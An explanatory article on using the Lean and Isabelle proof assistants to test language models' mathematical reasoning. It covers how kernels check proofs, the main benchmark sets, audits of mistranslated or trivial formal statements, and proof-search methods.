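# Lean and Isabelle as Tests of Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models

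## How Lean and Isabelle check a proof

Lean and Isabelle are proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs written in a formal language. They accept a proof only if each step follows by the rules of a fixed formal logic. Mathematicians and computer scientists built such systems to verify theorems, software and hardware. Since about 2020, researchers have also used them to test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a typical test, the model receives formal statements, which are theorems written in the proof assistant's language without their proofs, and writes a proof for each. The model's score is the share of theorems for which the proof assistant accepts its proof.

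Whether that score measures mathematical reasoning depends on many details of the test, starting with what it takes for Lean or Isabelle to accept a proof.

The method appeals to testers because the other ways of grading mathematics are weak. Comparing a model's final answer with the known one is easy, but a bad argument can produce a right answer. For example, striking out the two sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct, although the method is invalid. Many theorems also have no final answer to compare. A tester can instead ask for a full proof in prose, but then somebody has to judge it. Expert mathematicians are slow and expensive, while a second language model is fast but can miss gaps in the first one's proof.

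Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of language models in formal mathematics, argue that a proof assistant's check is stronger evidence than a learned model's score or critique, because the check follows explicit rules and anyone can repeat it. They also note that the check establishes that an exact formal statement follows from the declared logic, axioms and libraries, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

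### An easy theorem in Lean

The sum of two even numbers is even. In prose the proof takes a line: if m = 2a and n = 2b, then m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). The theorem is a teaching example in Lean's official textbook, and a version of it in Lean 4, the current release line, looks like this:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
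    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exists a + b
  rw [ha, hb]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line defines a natural number n (type `Nat`) as even if there is a k with n = 2k. `Prop` is the type of propositions. The next two lines are the formal statement. They name the theorem, introduce two numbers m and n, and give the names `hm` and `hn` to the assumptions that m and n are even. The claim comes after the last colon. The word `by` opens the proof, so in a test the model would receive everything up to that word and have to write the five lines below it.

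Each of those five lines is a tactic, a command that proves a goal or reduces it to simpler ones. A goal is what the proof still has to establish at a given point, together with the assumptions available there. Lean displays it with the sign ⊢ in front of the claim. At the start the goal is:

```lean
m n : Nat
hm : IsEven m
hn : IsEven n
⊢ IsEven (m + n)
```

The table follows the goal through the proof. It omits `m n : Nat`, which stays in place throughout.

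| Tactic | Goal afterwards | What the tactic does |
|---|---|---|
| `obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm` | `hn : IsEven n`, `a : Nat`, `ha : m = 2 * a` ⊢ `IsEven (m + n)` | Unpacks "m is even" into a number a and the equation m = 2a |
| `obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn` | `a b : Nat`, `ha : m = 2 * a`, `hb : n = 2 * b` ⊢ `IsEven (m + n)` | Does the same for n |
| `exists a + b` | same assumptions ⊢ `m + n = 2 * (a + b)` | Names a + b as the number whose double is m + n |
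| `rw [ha, hb]` | same assumptions ⊢ `2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b)` | Rewrites m as 2a and n as 2b |
| `rw [Nat.mul_add]` | no goals left | Multiplies out the right-hand side with a library theorem; both sides now agree, and `rw` closes the goal |

The third line is the only one that contains anything like an idea. If a model writes `exists a` there, the goal becomes m + n = 2a. The first rewriting turns this into 2a + 2b = 2a, and the last tactic fails because the goal contains no product with a sum in it. Lean then reports an error and the goal at which the proof failed. The testing software can pass this message back to the model for another try.

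### What Lean's kernel checks

The five tactics are instructions for building a proof term, an expression in Lean's underlying logic. The proof term is the proof in Lean's strict sense, and a small core program called the kernel checks it.

Lean's logic is a dependent type theory. Every expression has a type. For example, 3 has type `Nat`, and a function from natural numbers to natural numbers has type `Nat → Nat`. Propositions are also types, and a proof of a proposition is an expression of that type. A proof of "P implies Q" is therefore a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof of "for every x, p(x)" is a function that takes x and returns a proof of p(x). The theory is called dependent because the type of a function's result can depend on the value of its input, as it does here. A proof of "there is an x with p(x)" consists of a particular x and a proof of p(x) for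 that x.

Written with Lean's named rules for "there is", the term for the even-numbers theorem has the following shape, where `e` stands for the part that comes from the two rewriting steps. The term that Lean prints for the tactic proof differs in detail.

```lean
fun m n hm hn =>
  Exists.elim hm (fun a ha =>
    Exists.elim hn (fun b hb =>
      Exists.intro (a + b) e))
```

The first line makes the proof a function of two numbers and two proofs of evenness. The second line opens `hm` so that the rest of the proof can use its number a and equation `ha`, and the third does the same with `hn`. The last line pairs the number a + b with `e`, a proof that m + n = 2(a + b). The kernel computes the type of the whole expression and compares it with the statement of the theorem. If `e` proved some other equation, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the term.

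The kernel checks a term the same way however it was produced. Jiang and colleagues note that tactics can therefore be untrusted programs, since a proof is accepted only if what they produce passes the kernel's check. A tactic can search for minutes or contain mistakes, and a language model can write thousands of useless attempts, but no false step gets through unless the kernel itself has a bug. Testers must still screen for `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal and produces only a warning.

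A term refers to earlier theorems by name, as the example refers to `Nat.mul_add`, so the kernel does not have to expand each proof down to the axioms. Real proofs would be unmanageable otherwise, and *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* (2026) credits this sharing with making a library of 283,000 theorems feasible. The kernel also computes. Lean accepts 2 + 3 = 5 with no argument beyond "both sides are the same" because both sides reduce to the same number. Other people can write their own checkers for the same terms. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, several of these checkers accept a 112.1-million-line export of Lean's whole main library, and the fastest takes about a minute.

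### The same theorem in Isabelle

Isabelle supports several logics. Nearly everyone who tests models with it uses Isabelle/HOL, the version for higher-order logic, so "Isabelle" here means that version. The comments between `(*` and `*)` show the state of the proof.

```isabelle
lemma even_plus_even:
  fixes m n :: nat
  assumes "∃k. m = 2 * k" and "∃k. n = 2 * k"
  shows "∃k. m + n = 2 * k"
proof -
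  (* goal: ∃k. m + n = 2 * k *)
  from assms(1) obtain a where ha: "m = 2 * a" by blast
  (* same goal; new fact ha: m = 2 * a *)
  from assms(2) obtain b where hb: "n = 2 * b" by blast
  (* same goal; new fact hb: n = 2 * b *)
  have "m + n = 2 * (a + b)"
    using ha hb by (simp add: algebra_simps)
  (* same goal; new fact: m + n = 2 * (a + b) *)
  then show ?thesis by blast
  (* no goals left *)
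qed
```

The first four lines state the result, giving its name, two natural numbers, two assumptions and a claim. This version writes out the definition of evenness, which the Lean version referred to by name. `proof -` opens the proof and leaves the goal unchanged. The first `obtain` line uses the first assumption, which Isabelle calls `assms(1)`, to introduce a number a with m = 2a. This step is itself a claim that needs a proof, which `blast`, an automatic procedure for logical reasoning, provides. The second `obtain` line does the same for n.

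The `have` line states the main equation. Isabelle's simplifier, `simp`, proves it from `ha` and `hb` using rules for rearranging sums and products. In the next line, `?thesis` stands for the lemma's claim, which `blast` proves by using a + b as the required number. `qed` ends the proof.

Isabelle's kernel works differently from Lean's. Isabelle is mostly written in the language ML, and it represents a theorem as a value of a special type, `thm`. ML's type system ensures that only the kernel's own functions can create such values, and each function corresponds to a rule of the logic. One takes a proposition P and returns the theorem "P, on the assumption P". Another takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns "B". Procedures such as `blast` and `simp` can search in any way, but they must call these functions to obtain a theorem. By default Isabelle therefore keeps no complete proof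 term for later inspection, and the existence of the `thm` value is the evidence that the theorem was proved. Wenzel's *Interactive Theorem Provers from the perspective of Isabelle/Isar* describes the general plan of such systems as a strong logic at the bottom with many layers of tools around it.

Isabelle and Lean also use different logics. Isabelle's higher-order logic has types for numbers, truth values and functions, and a statement can range over all functions or all sets of numbers. Its types cannot depend on values, however, whereas Lean has a type of lists of length n for each number n. In *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, the slides of a 2025 talk, Eberl calls Isabelle's logic simpler and less expressive than Lean's and says the system focuses on good automation and high performance. The mathematics that can be proved in Lean's type theory is still closely related to that of ordinary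 set theory. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that set theory translates into this kind of type theory, and that a version of the type theory translates back into set theory with some additional very large sets. For the competition and textbook problems in most tests, the choice of logic probably matters less than how people write proofs in each system.

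### Tactic scripts and declarative proofs

A reader who sees only the five tactics of the Lean proof, without the table, has to work out the goal after each one. Lean's textbook acknowledges this drawback but notes that tactic proofs can be shorter and easier to write. The Isabelle proof includes its intermediate claims because it is written in Isar, a declarative language in which the author states what holds at each point and justifies it. Isabelle also has an older style, the apply-script, which resembles a list of Lean tactics. The official tutorial *Theory Isar* compares apply-scripts to assembly language and Isar proofs to structured programs with comments.

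The contrast is one of habit more than of possibility, for Lean allows structured proofs as well. The last three tactics of the example could give way to this:

```lean
  have h : m + n = 2 * (a + b) := calc
    m + n = 2 * a + 2 * b := by rw [ha, hb]
    _ = 2 * (a + b) := by rw [Nat.mul_add]
  exact ⟨a + b, h⟩
```

`have` states the equation and names it `h`. `calc` introduces a chain of equalities, each with its own short proof, and the underscore repeats the previous right-hand side. The final line supplies the number a + b together with the equation. *IsaMini* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places Lean between the two styles because Lean has declarative syntax but its proofs still rely heavily on tactics.

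Declarative proofs suit language models because the model can write the outline and leave the small steps to automatic procedures. But a model can make mistakes in Isar that have little to do with mathematics. Xu and colleagues point to the word pairs "also … finally" and "moreover … ultimately", which mean nearly the same thing in English. In Isar, the first pair chains equations and inequalities together, while the second collects facts for a later step. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier system in which syntax errors made up 76% of the failures to produce Isar. A model that fails such a test may therefore have found the right argument but used the wrong connective.

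Researchers designed a simpler proof language for Isabelle, MiniLang, to test how much the notation affects a model's success rate. They translated about 85% of the proofs in Isabelle's public archive into MiniLang, then trained models on MiniLang and on Isar and compared them on about 3,000 goals from the archive. MiniLang improved the success rate on a first attempt by up to 29%. It also comes with an improved version of Isabelle's strongest automatic tool, so the notation may not account for all of the improvement. Even so, the result suggests that a success rate depends on the proof language and its tools as well as on the model.

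### Libraries and automation

Both people and models prove serious theorems by building on earlier results rather than starting from the axioms. The main shared library for Lean is Mathlib. According to Hales, it held nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in October 2026, in 2.5 million lines of code by more than 700 contributors. Any proof can cite any of those theorems, so a model that needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality doesn't have to prove it, but does have to know or find its name and form.

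Isabelle comes with a library of about 900,000 lines (as of 2025), and its users publish more work in the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP). In 2025, Eberl counted 929 AFP articles by 566 authors, with about 300,000 lemmas in 5.3 million lines. The AFP has about twice as many lines as Mathlib, but the comparison is rough because Mathlib is one connected library, mostly of pure mathematics, while the AFP is organized like a journal. Its articles also cover computer science, logic and physics, and no other article builds on most of them.

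These libraries also matter to a test because of pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. Mathlib and the AFP are public, so a model may already have seen a lot of Lean or Isabelle, including proofs of the test's theorems.

Isabelle also has Sledgehammer, a tool that a user or a model can call on a goal. It first picks facts from the library that look relevant, often several hundred. It then translates the goal and these facts into the simpler languages of external automatic provers, such as E, Vampire and Z3, and runs those provers. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer tries to rebuild it inside Isabelle, usually as a single line that names the facts the proof needed. *Proof Formalization with Strong Automation and LLMs* (Kaliszyk,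 2026) draws this process as a round trip from the proof assistant to the external provers and back. Users don't have to trust the external provers, because Isabelle's kernel checks the rebuilt proof like any other.

Lean has no tool of quite the same standing, but its automation has grown. Lean's home page now advertises `grind`, a tactic that settles systems of linear inequalities and many case distinctions with a one-word command. A single command can therefore perform anything from one rewriting step to a long search.

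### From early Isabelle work to Lean 4

The first version of Isabelle dates from 1986, and its developers worked mainly in Cambridge and Munich. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013. In 2017, Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl split off part of Lean 3's core library to start Mathlib.

GPT-f, which OpenAI presented in 2020, was the first well-known language model for formal proof. Jiang and colleagues recount that it wrote proofs for Metamath, a minimal system with a very explicit proof format, and that the maintainers of Metamath's main library accepted 23 of its shorter proofs of known theorems. Over the next few years, researchers worked mainly with Isabelle and Lean 3. In Isabelle, they had models translate problems from English into formal statements and used the results as training data. Another Isabelle project, Thor, let a model send suitable goals to external automatic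 provers. In Lean 3, researchers at OpenAI, Meta and several universities trained models to propose the next tactic for a given goal.

Lean 4 then replaced Lean 3, and the Mathlib community finished moving its library over in 2023. The systems that made headlines afterwards used Lean 4. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean, after experts had translated them by hand. The results for DeepSeek-Prover, Goedel-Prover and Seed-Prover, three later lines of models trained for formal proof, are also in Lean. By 2025, Xu and colleagues found that only 8 of 58 recent papers on machine learning for theorem proving were based on Isabelle, and researchers who had switched to Lean cited the tools and Isar itself as reasons. The same group found that 30 of 46 papers since 2024 dealt exclusively with competition mathematics. Claims about a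 model's ability to write formal proofs are therefore mostly about competition problems in Lean 4.

Researchers still use Isabelle with current models. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task) that search for facts, call Sledgehammer and read the state of a proof as they write. That same spring, language models in the project behind *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) turned the point-set half of a standard topology textbook into Isar proofs that Isabelle checks.

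## How a mathematical problem becomes a formal test item

Problem B2 of the 2006 Putnam competition, North America's main mathematics contest for undergraduates, concerns a set X of n real numbers, with n at least 1. Contestants had to show that X has a nonempty subset S whose sum lies within 1/(n + 1) of a whole number. Before a model can attempt this in Lean, somebody has to write the claim as a formal statement, for example like this:

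```lean
theorem putnam_2006_b2 (n : ℕ) (hn : 0 < n)
    (X : Finset ℝ) (hX : X.card = n) :
    ∃ S ⊆ X, S.Nonempty ∧
      ∃ m : ℤ, |m + ∑ s ∈ S, s| ≤ 1 / (n + 1) := by
  sorry
```

The formalizer chooses a type for every object. Here n is a natural number (ℕ), X is a finite set of real numbers (`Finset ℝ`) and m is an integer (ℤ). The conditions on n and X become the assumptions `hn` and `hX`. The model has to replace the placeholder `sorry` with a proof.

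Even a short statement like this contains choices that are easy to get wrong. The inequality compares real numbers, so Lean converts n to a real number before dividing. In natural-number arithmetic, 1/(n + 1) would round down to 0, and the theorem would require a subset whose sum is exactly a whole number, which most sets don't have. The choices also differ between systems. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) states this problem in Lean, Isabelle and Coq, a third proof assistant, since renamed Rocq. The Lean version makes X finite through its type, while the Isabelle version needs an explicit assumption. The team of seven spent an average of about 25 minutes on each statement, and a second person took another 10 to check it.

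### The main test sets

The most widely used test set is miniF2F, which Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) built so that researchers could compare models across proof assistants. It has 488 problems, half for testing and half for development. The 244 test problems include 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), 60 from the American school contests AMC and AIME, and 130 from MATH, a collection of school-level competition problems graded by difficulty. The remaining 34 are exercises from other sources. A model that fails every IMO problem can still score 92%. Most of the problems are algebra, number theory or inequalities, because geometry and combinatorics were hard to state in most proof assistants.

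In *ProofNet*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) moved to undergraduate mathematics. They took most of their 371 problems from standard textbooks in analysis, algebra and topology, and gave each problem a prose statement and an informal proof. PutnamBench covers similar topics at contest difficulty. It began with 640 problems and now has 672 in Lean.

PISA is an Isabelle test set built from theorems in the Archive of Formal Proofs, with the proofs removed. The theorems are already formal, so they need no translation from prose. Every item is provable, and its meaning depends on its original author's definitions. Xu and colleagues used PISA to compare MiniLang with Isar. Zheng and colleagues object to tests drawn from a library because the results don't carry over to other systems and many library lemmas are technical by-products with no counterpart in ordinary mathematics.

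| Test set | Source | Size | Level | Proof assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | School contests, IMO, MATH, exercises | 488 (244 for testing) | High school to Olympiad | Lean, Isabelle, Metamath, HOL Light (the last only in part) |
| ProofNet | Textbooks | 371 | Undergraduate | Lean |
| PutnamBench | Putnam competition | 672 in Lean | Undergraduate contest | Lean, Isabelle, Rocq (in part) |
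| PISA | Archive of Formal Proofs | About 3,000 test goals | Mixed, including computer science | Isabelle |

### Statements that are false by accident

The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement alone, so it cannot detect a mistranslation of the prose problem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. As a test item, it would look like this:

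```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : n ≥ 3) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  sorry
```

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A Lean version that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Excluding the case where all three numbers are 0 would not fix it, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The formalizer has to require that a and b are both positive.

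Lean still accepts the faulty version as a well-formed statement. No model can prove it, so unless the tester notices the fault, the item counts as a failure for every model.

Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input of its type, so Mathlib assigns values where a mathematician would call the result undefined. Dividing by 0 gives 0, and so does the square root of a negative number. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a case from FormalMATH, a set of 5,560 Lean problems. The prose problem claims that the numbers a² + 1 form a proper subset of the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. This is true, because b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1. But the formalizer used natural numbers throughout, so b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2, 3 and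 4. The formal statement is false because the second expression then takes the values 5, 10, 17 and so on, but never 2, which is a² + 1 for a = 1.

Notation can also mislead. More than two years after PutnamBench appeared, *Maestro* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for formal proof, reported an error in PutnamBench's version of Putnam 2017 B3. In this problem, f is a power series whose coefficients are all 0 or 1, and f(2/3) = 3/2. Contestants must prove that f(1/2) is irrational. The formalizer wrote `Irrational (f 1/2)`, which in Lean means that f(1)/2 is irrational. But f(1) is the sum of the coefficients, and infinitely many of them are 1, so the sum diverges. Lean gives this sum the value 0, so f(1)/2 is also 0, which is rational.

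### Statements that are trivial by accident

A mistranslation can also make a theorem far too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show this with an early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean. One of its problems, from the 2011 IMO shortlist, concerns an infinite periodic word W in two letters. The smallest period N of the word is greater than 2ⁿ, and the solver has to show that at least n finite words of a certain kind occur in it. In simplified form, the formalizer's assumptions about N were these:

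```lean
(hN : 2 ^ n < N)
(hW : Periodic W N)
(hmin : ∀ k < N, ¬ Periodic W k)
```

The last line is meant to rule out periods smaller than N, but it allows k to be 0. Shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period of every word. Since N is greater than 0, `hmin` implies that 0 is not a period of W. These assumptions contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction, so a model can prove the theorem in a few lines without any combinatorics. The kernel correctly accepts that proof, because the formal statement does follow from its assumptions. Requiring k to be positive fixes the statement.

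A formal statement can also become trivial without containing a contradiction. In one ProofNet exercise, students must show that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. A Sylow p-subgroup here is a subgroup whose size is the highest power of p that divides 312. The formal version left out the conditions that p is prime and divides 312, so a model could choose p = 1, for which the subgroup contains only the identity element and is normal in any group.

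A test set can contain both false statements, which lower a model's score, and trivial ones, which raise it, so the overall score may look plausible even when many of the items are wrong.

### What audits found

The most thorough audit, *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025), compared all 488 Lean statements in miniF2F with their prose versions and corrected more than 300. Sixteen of the original statements were unprovable, 13 of them in the test half, so a model could prove at most about 95% of the original test half.

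One of the 16 assumes that ∛r + 1/∛r = 3 for a number r and claims that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The formalizer wrote ∛r as r^(1/3). For negative r, Mathlib defines this power through complex numbers, and its value is half the cube root of |r|, which is positive. Some negative r therefore satisfies the assumption, but r³ + 1/r³ is then negative and cannot be 5778.

Most of the other errors made the problems easier. One IMO problem asks for an inequality and the cases in which equality holds, but the formal version contained only the inequality. The formalizer of an AIME problem added assumptions that three denominators are not zero, which contestants would have had to work out themselves.

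Ospanov and colleagues released two corrected versions. In v2s ("simplified"), the prose and formal statements match, and both contain the answer where the problem has one. In v2c ("competition"), IMO and AMC problems have their original form, so the model must often find the answer as well as prove it. The researchers gave five models 32 attempts at each test problem. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

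| Model | Original | v2s | v2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0 | 41.0 | 38.1 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2 | 48.4 | 46.3 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4 | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| Goedel-V2 | 82.0 | 74.2 | 72.5 |

Every model scored between 5 and 10 points lower on v2s than on the original, but their order stayed the same, so the errors distorted these models' scores more than their ranking. The overall drop combines gains and losses. The models solved between 4 and 8 of the 13 test problems that had been unprovable in the original. On the 45 problems that the original had simplified most, Goedel-V2 fell from 42 solved to 36 and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL from 21 to 10.

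*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports errors in 118 of ProofNet's 371 entries, nearly a third. The researchers went through the set three times, each time reading every statement, searching for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, and running a proving model to see whether its proofs exploited a flaw they had missed. They released the corrected set as ProofNet#. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that models score lower once the weakened statements are repaired.

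Auditors make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrongly claim that the formal version of a ProofNet linear algebra exercise omits a necessary assumption, that the vector space V has finite dimension. The theorem needs only a complement to a subspace of V. Mathlib accepts the axiom of choice, which guarantees that every subspace of a vector space has a complement, in any dimension. The formal version is therefore true, though more general than the exercise.

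*Maestro* proves in Lean that two PutnamBench statements are false, and it finds 20 more false statements in four other test sets. This kind of search cannot find statements that are true but too weak, so PutnamBench has at least two faulty statements and may have more.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five test sets, about 10,000 problems including repeats. One checker, for example, looks for divisions in a statement and issues a warning if it can't prove that the divisor is not zero. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, but only 398 came with a certificate that a statement was faulty. Half of those 398 arose because files in one set, ProverBench, declared facts as axioms.

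The researchers corrected 20 of the certified statements by hand and gave two models both versions. Neither model solved any of the original 20. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected versions, and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

The checkers also reported three counterexamples in miniF2F-v2s, although Ospanov and colleagues say they have proofs of all its theorems. A theorem with a proof cannot have a counterexample, so the two groups may have used different snapshots of the files. At least five versions of miniF2F are in wide use, and papers often don't specify which one they tested.

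### Problems that ask for an answer

Many contest problems ask the solver to "find" or "determine" something, so they can't be stated as theorems until someone supplies the answer. Zheng and colleagues wrote the answer into the formal statement, and acknowledged that this sometimes makes the task much easier. For example, problem 5 of the 1997 IMO asks for all pairs of positive integers x and y such that x^(y²) = y^x. The miniF2F version lists the three solutions, (1, 1), (16, 2) and (27, 3), and the model only has to prove that there are no others.

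Tsoukalas and colleagues estimate that about 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer of this kind. They put each answer in a separate definition, outside the theorem. A tester can then give the model the correct answer, as miniF2F does, or leave the definition blank for the model to complete.

If the definition of the answer is left blank, a model can fill it in by restating the question. In the 1997 problem, it could define the answer as "the set of all pairs that satisfy the equation". The theorem would then state only that this set equals itself, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof. *h1* (2026), which presents a system for automated theorem proving, does not count such outputs as solutions. It either fixes the answer in advance or requires a specific object that meets stated conditions, and it drops problems where both approaches would change the question. Without these restrictions,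 a person would have to judge whether the model's definition answers the question, because the kernel cannot.

The five models in the table scored only 2 to 4 points lower on v2c, where many problems no longer include the answer, than on v2s. This difference probably understates the difficulty of finding answers, because most miniF2F problems are the same in both versions. Ospanov and colleagues report that the two strongest models solved about half as many IMO problems in v2c as in the original, although other corrections contributed to that drop.

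Restoring the original questions also created new chances for error. In one v2c problem from the 2021 AMC, the prose options include 0, 1 and log₂ 5, while the options in the formal statement are 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The mismatch does little harm because both lists contain the correct answer, 2.

### How testers check the translation

The usual safeguard is review by a second expert. Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026) had at least one other person review each of the 200 graduate-level problems in *FormalProofBench*. Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) had an independent expert review a set of 341 research-oriented tasks in *AutoformBench*, then checked the statements themselves with the help of current models.

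Expert review still misses many errors in formal statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems from a leading journal, which people formalized and reviewed. Three rounds of auditing with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the formalizations. In seven other cases, the journal paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Larger collections need continual correction. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a growing collection of research problems in Lean, reported 291 corrected statements in May 2026. By October the number of corrections had reached 511, in a collection of 3,604 statements.

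When a model translates the problem, researchers often check the translation by back-translation, in which one model turns the formal statement back into prose and another compares that prose with the original problem. This method produced the widely cited figure of 97% accuracy on miniF2F for Herald, a model that translates prose into Lean. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2025) puts the true figure at 67%, based on a Lean expert's judgement.

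Ospanov and colleagues repeated the comparison on the original test problems, allowing 128 translations of each. The automatic judge passed Herald on 97.5% of the problems, while human experts passed it on 62.7%. For a second translator, from the Kimina project, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%. The judge's and experts' figures are not directly comparable, because the experts checked only the first translation that Lean could compile, while the judge's score appears to count a problem as passed if any of the 128 translations passes. More attempts give a lenient judge more chances to pass a bad translation. With a single attempt, the judge was instead too strict, passing 58.6% of Kimina's translations where the experts passed 88.1%.

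These errors matter most when a model has to translate a problem and then prove its own translation. Ospanov and colleagues combined Kimina's translator with its prover on the original test set. Lean accepted a proof for 60.2% of the problems, but only 35.2% remained after the researchers removed proofs of greatly simplified versions. On v2s, the figures were 62.3% and 58.6%. Much of the original gap therefore came from faults in the test set, including its prose problem statements.

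Other researchers ask a model directly whether a formal statement matches its prose. *CriticLean* (2025) includes a test of such judges on 250 correct and 250 incorrect pairs of prose and Lean statements. The best general models scored above 80%, but 50 of the incorrect statements did not compile, which makes that part of the test easier.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues set a harder task, asking models to check 92 problems for six types of error. The problems were chosen mainly because people had already reported or corrected errors in them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. GPT-5.2 found 91%, and 24% of its reports were correct. Models like these can list possible errors for experts to check, but they can't establish that a test set is free of errors. The Annals audit suggests that newer models are more useful, although it did not measure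 how many errors they missed.

Measuring a judge also requires agreement on what counts as a faithful translation. *Fyan* (2026), which presents a system for formalizing whole documents, tested an automatic audit on 300 statements that were already labeled. The paper had to change 56 of the labels after adopting a stricter rule, which allows a formal statement to differ from the prose only by conversions that a reader sees at a glance. The audit still missed 46 unfaithful statements.

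Trying to prove the formal statement is also a useful check. A proof of its negation shows that the statement is false, and a suspiciously short proof often means that it is weaker than intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the formal version of problem 124 in a database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was trivial because the formal version was weaker than the question Erdős intended, a discrepancy nobody had noticed before.

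### When the definitions are new

The statements in most test sets are short and use concepts that Mathlib already defines. A person who knows Lean can check Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem by reading two lines. Research mathematics often needs definitions that Mathlib lacks, and an error in any of them can change what the final theorem means.

Buzzard's example is the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry. In November 2026, a formal statement of it proposed for the Formal Conjectures collection relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib just to state the problem. A reader would have to understand that code to know whether the statement is right.

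The company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups raises the same difficulty. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. His view is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably have made such a precise theorem false, but this evidence gives less certainty about the statement than the kernel gives about the proof.

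Sometimes the Lean code released with a paper does not contain the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of the mathematical results it published in October 2026. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of them does not state the main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. Paper 194, for instance, is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 question in commutative algebra. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so the formal check covers that corollary but not the full conjecture.

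## How models search for proofs and how attempts are scored

Once a formal statement is fixed, most language model systems search for a proof using one of four methods or a mixture of them. The methods differ in how much the model writes before Lean or Isabelle checks it, and in what feedback the model gets from a failure. "One attempt" can therefore mean a page of code in one test and several days of work in another.

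### One tactic at a time

In tree search, the model receives the current goal and proposes several next tactics. The proof assistant runs each one and returns either an error or the goals that remain. The search software drops the tactics that failed, picks one of the remaining goals and asks the model for tactics again. The results form a tree with the theorem at its root. Only one of the tactics proposed for a goal has to lead to a proof. But a tactic such as induction splits a goal into a base case and an inductive step, and the search has to prove both.

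*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) presents an open system of this kind for Lean. One small network proposes tactics and estimates how many steps a goal still needs, and this estimate guides where the search looks next. With 16 attempts per problem, the system proves 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems.

Such a search wastes much of its effort. In a typical NanoProof run, the network proposed the same tactic more than once at 32% of the points in the tree, which left fewer options to explore. Of the otherwise valid tactics, 18% led back to a goal already met on the same path. Lean can also accept a tactic that leaves an unprovable goal, as it does with the wrong choice `exists a` in the even-numbers theorem. A search can use its whole budget exploring below such a step.

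### The whole proof at once

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2 and the models in *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) all write complete proofs. The model receives the formal statement, usually reasons about it in prose, and then writes the proof. Lean checks the proof once. If Lean rejects it, the software discards it and the model starts over. On PutnamBench, an attempt by Pythagoras-Prover runs to about 18,700 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

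This method needs no special software, but the model never sees the goals between its tactics, so it has to work out what each tactic leaves to prove. Lean rejects even a long proof if one theorem name is wrong. Leang and colleagues sorted the errors in rejected proofs into seven categories, including unfinished goals, automatic tactics that could not complete a piece of algebra, confusion between integers and natural numbers, and invented theorem names. A proof with an invented name may still be mathematically sound, while an unfinished goal may mean that the argument has a gap.

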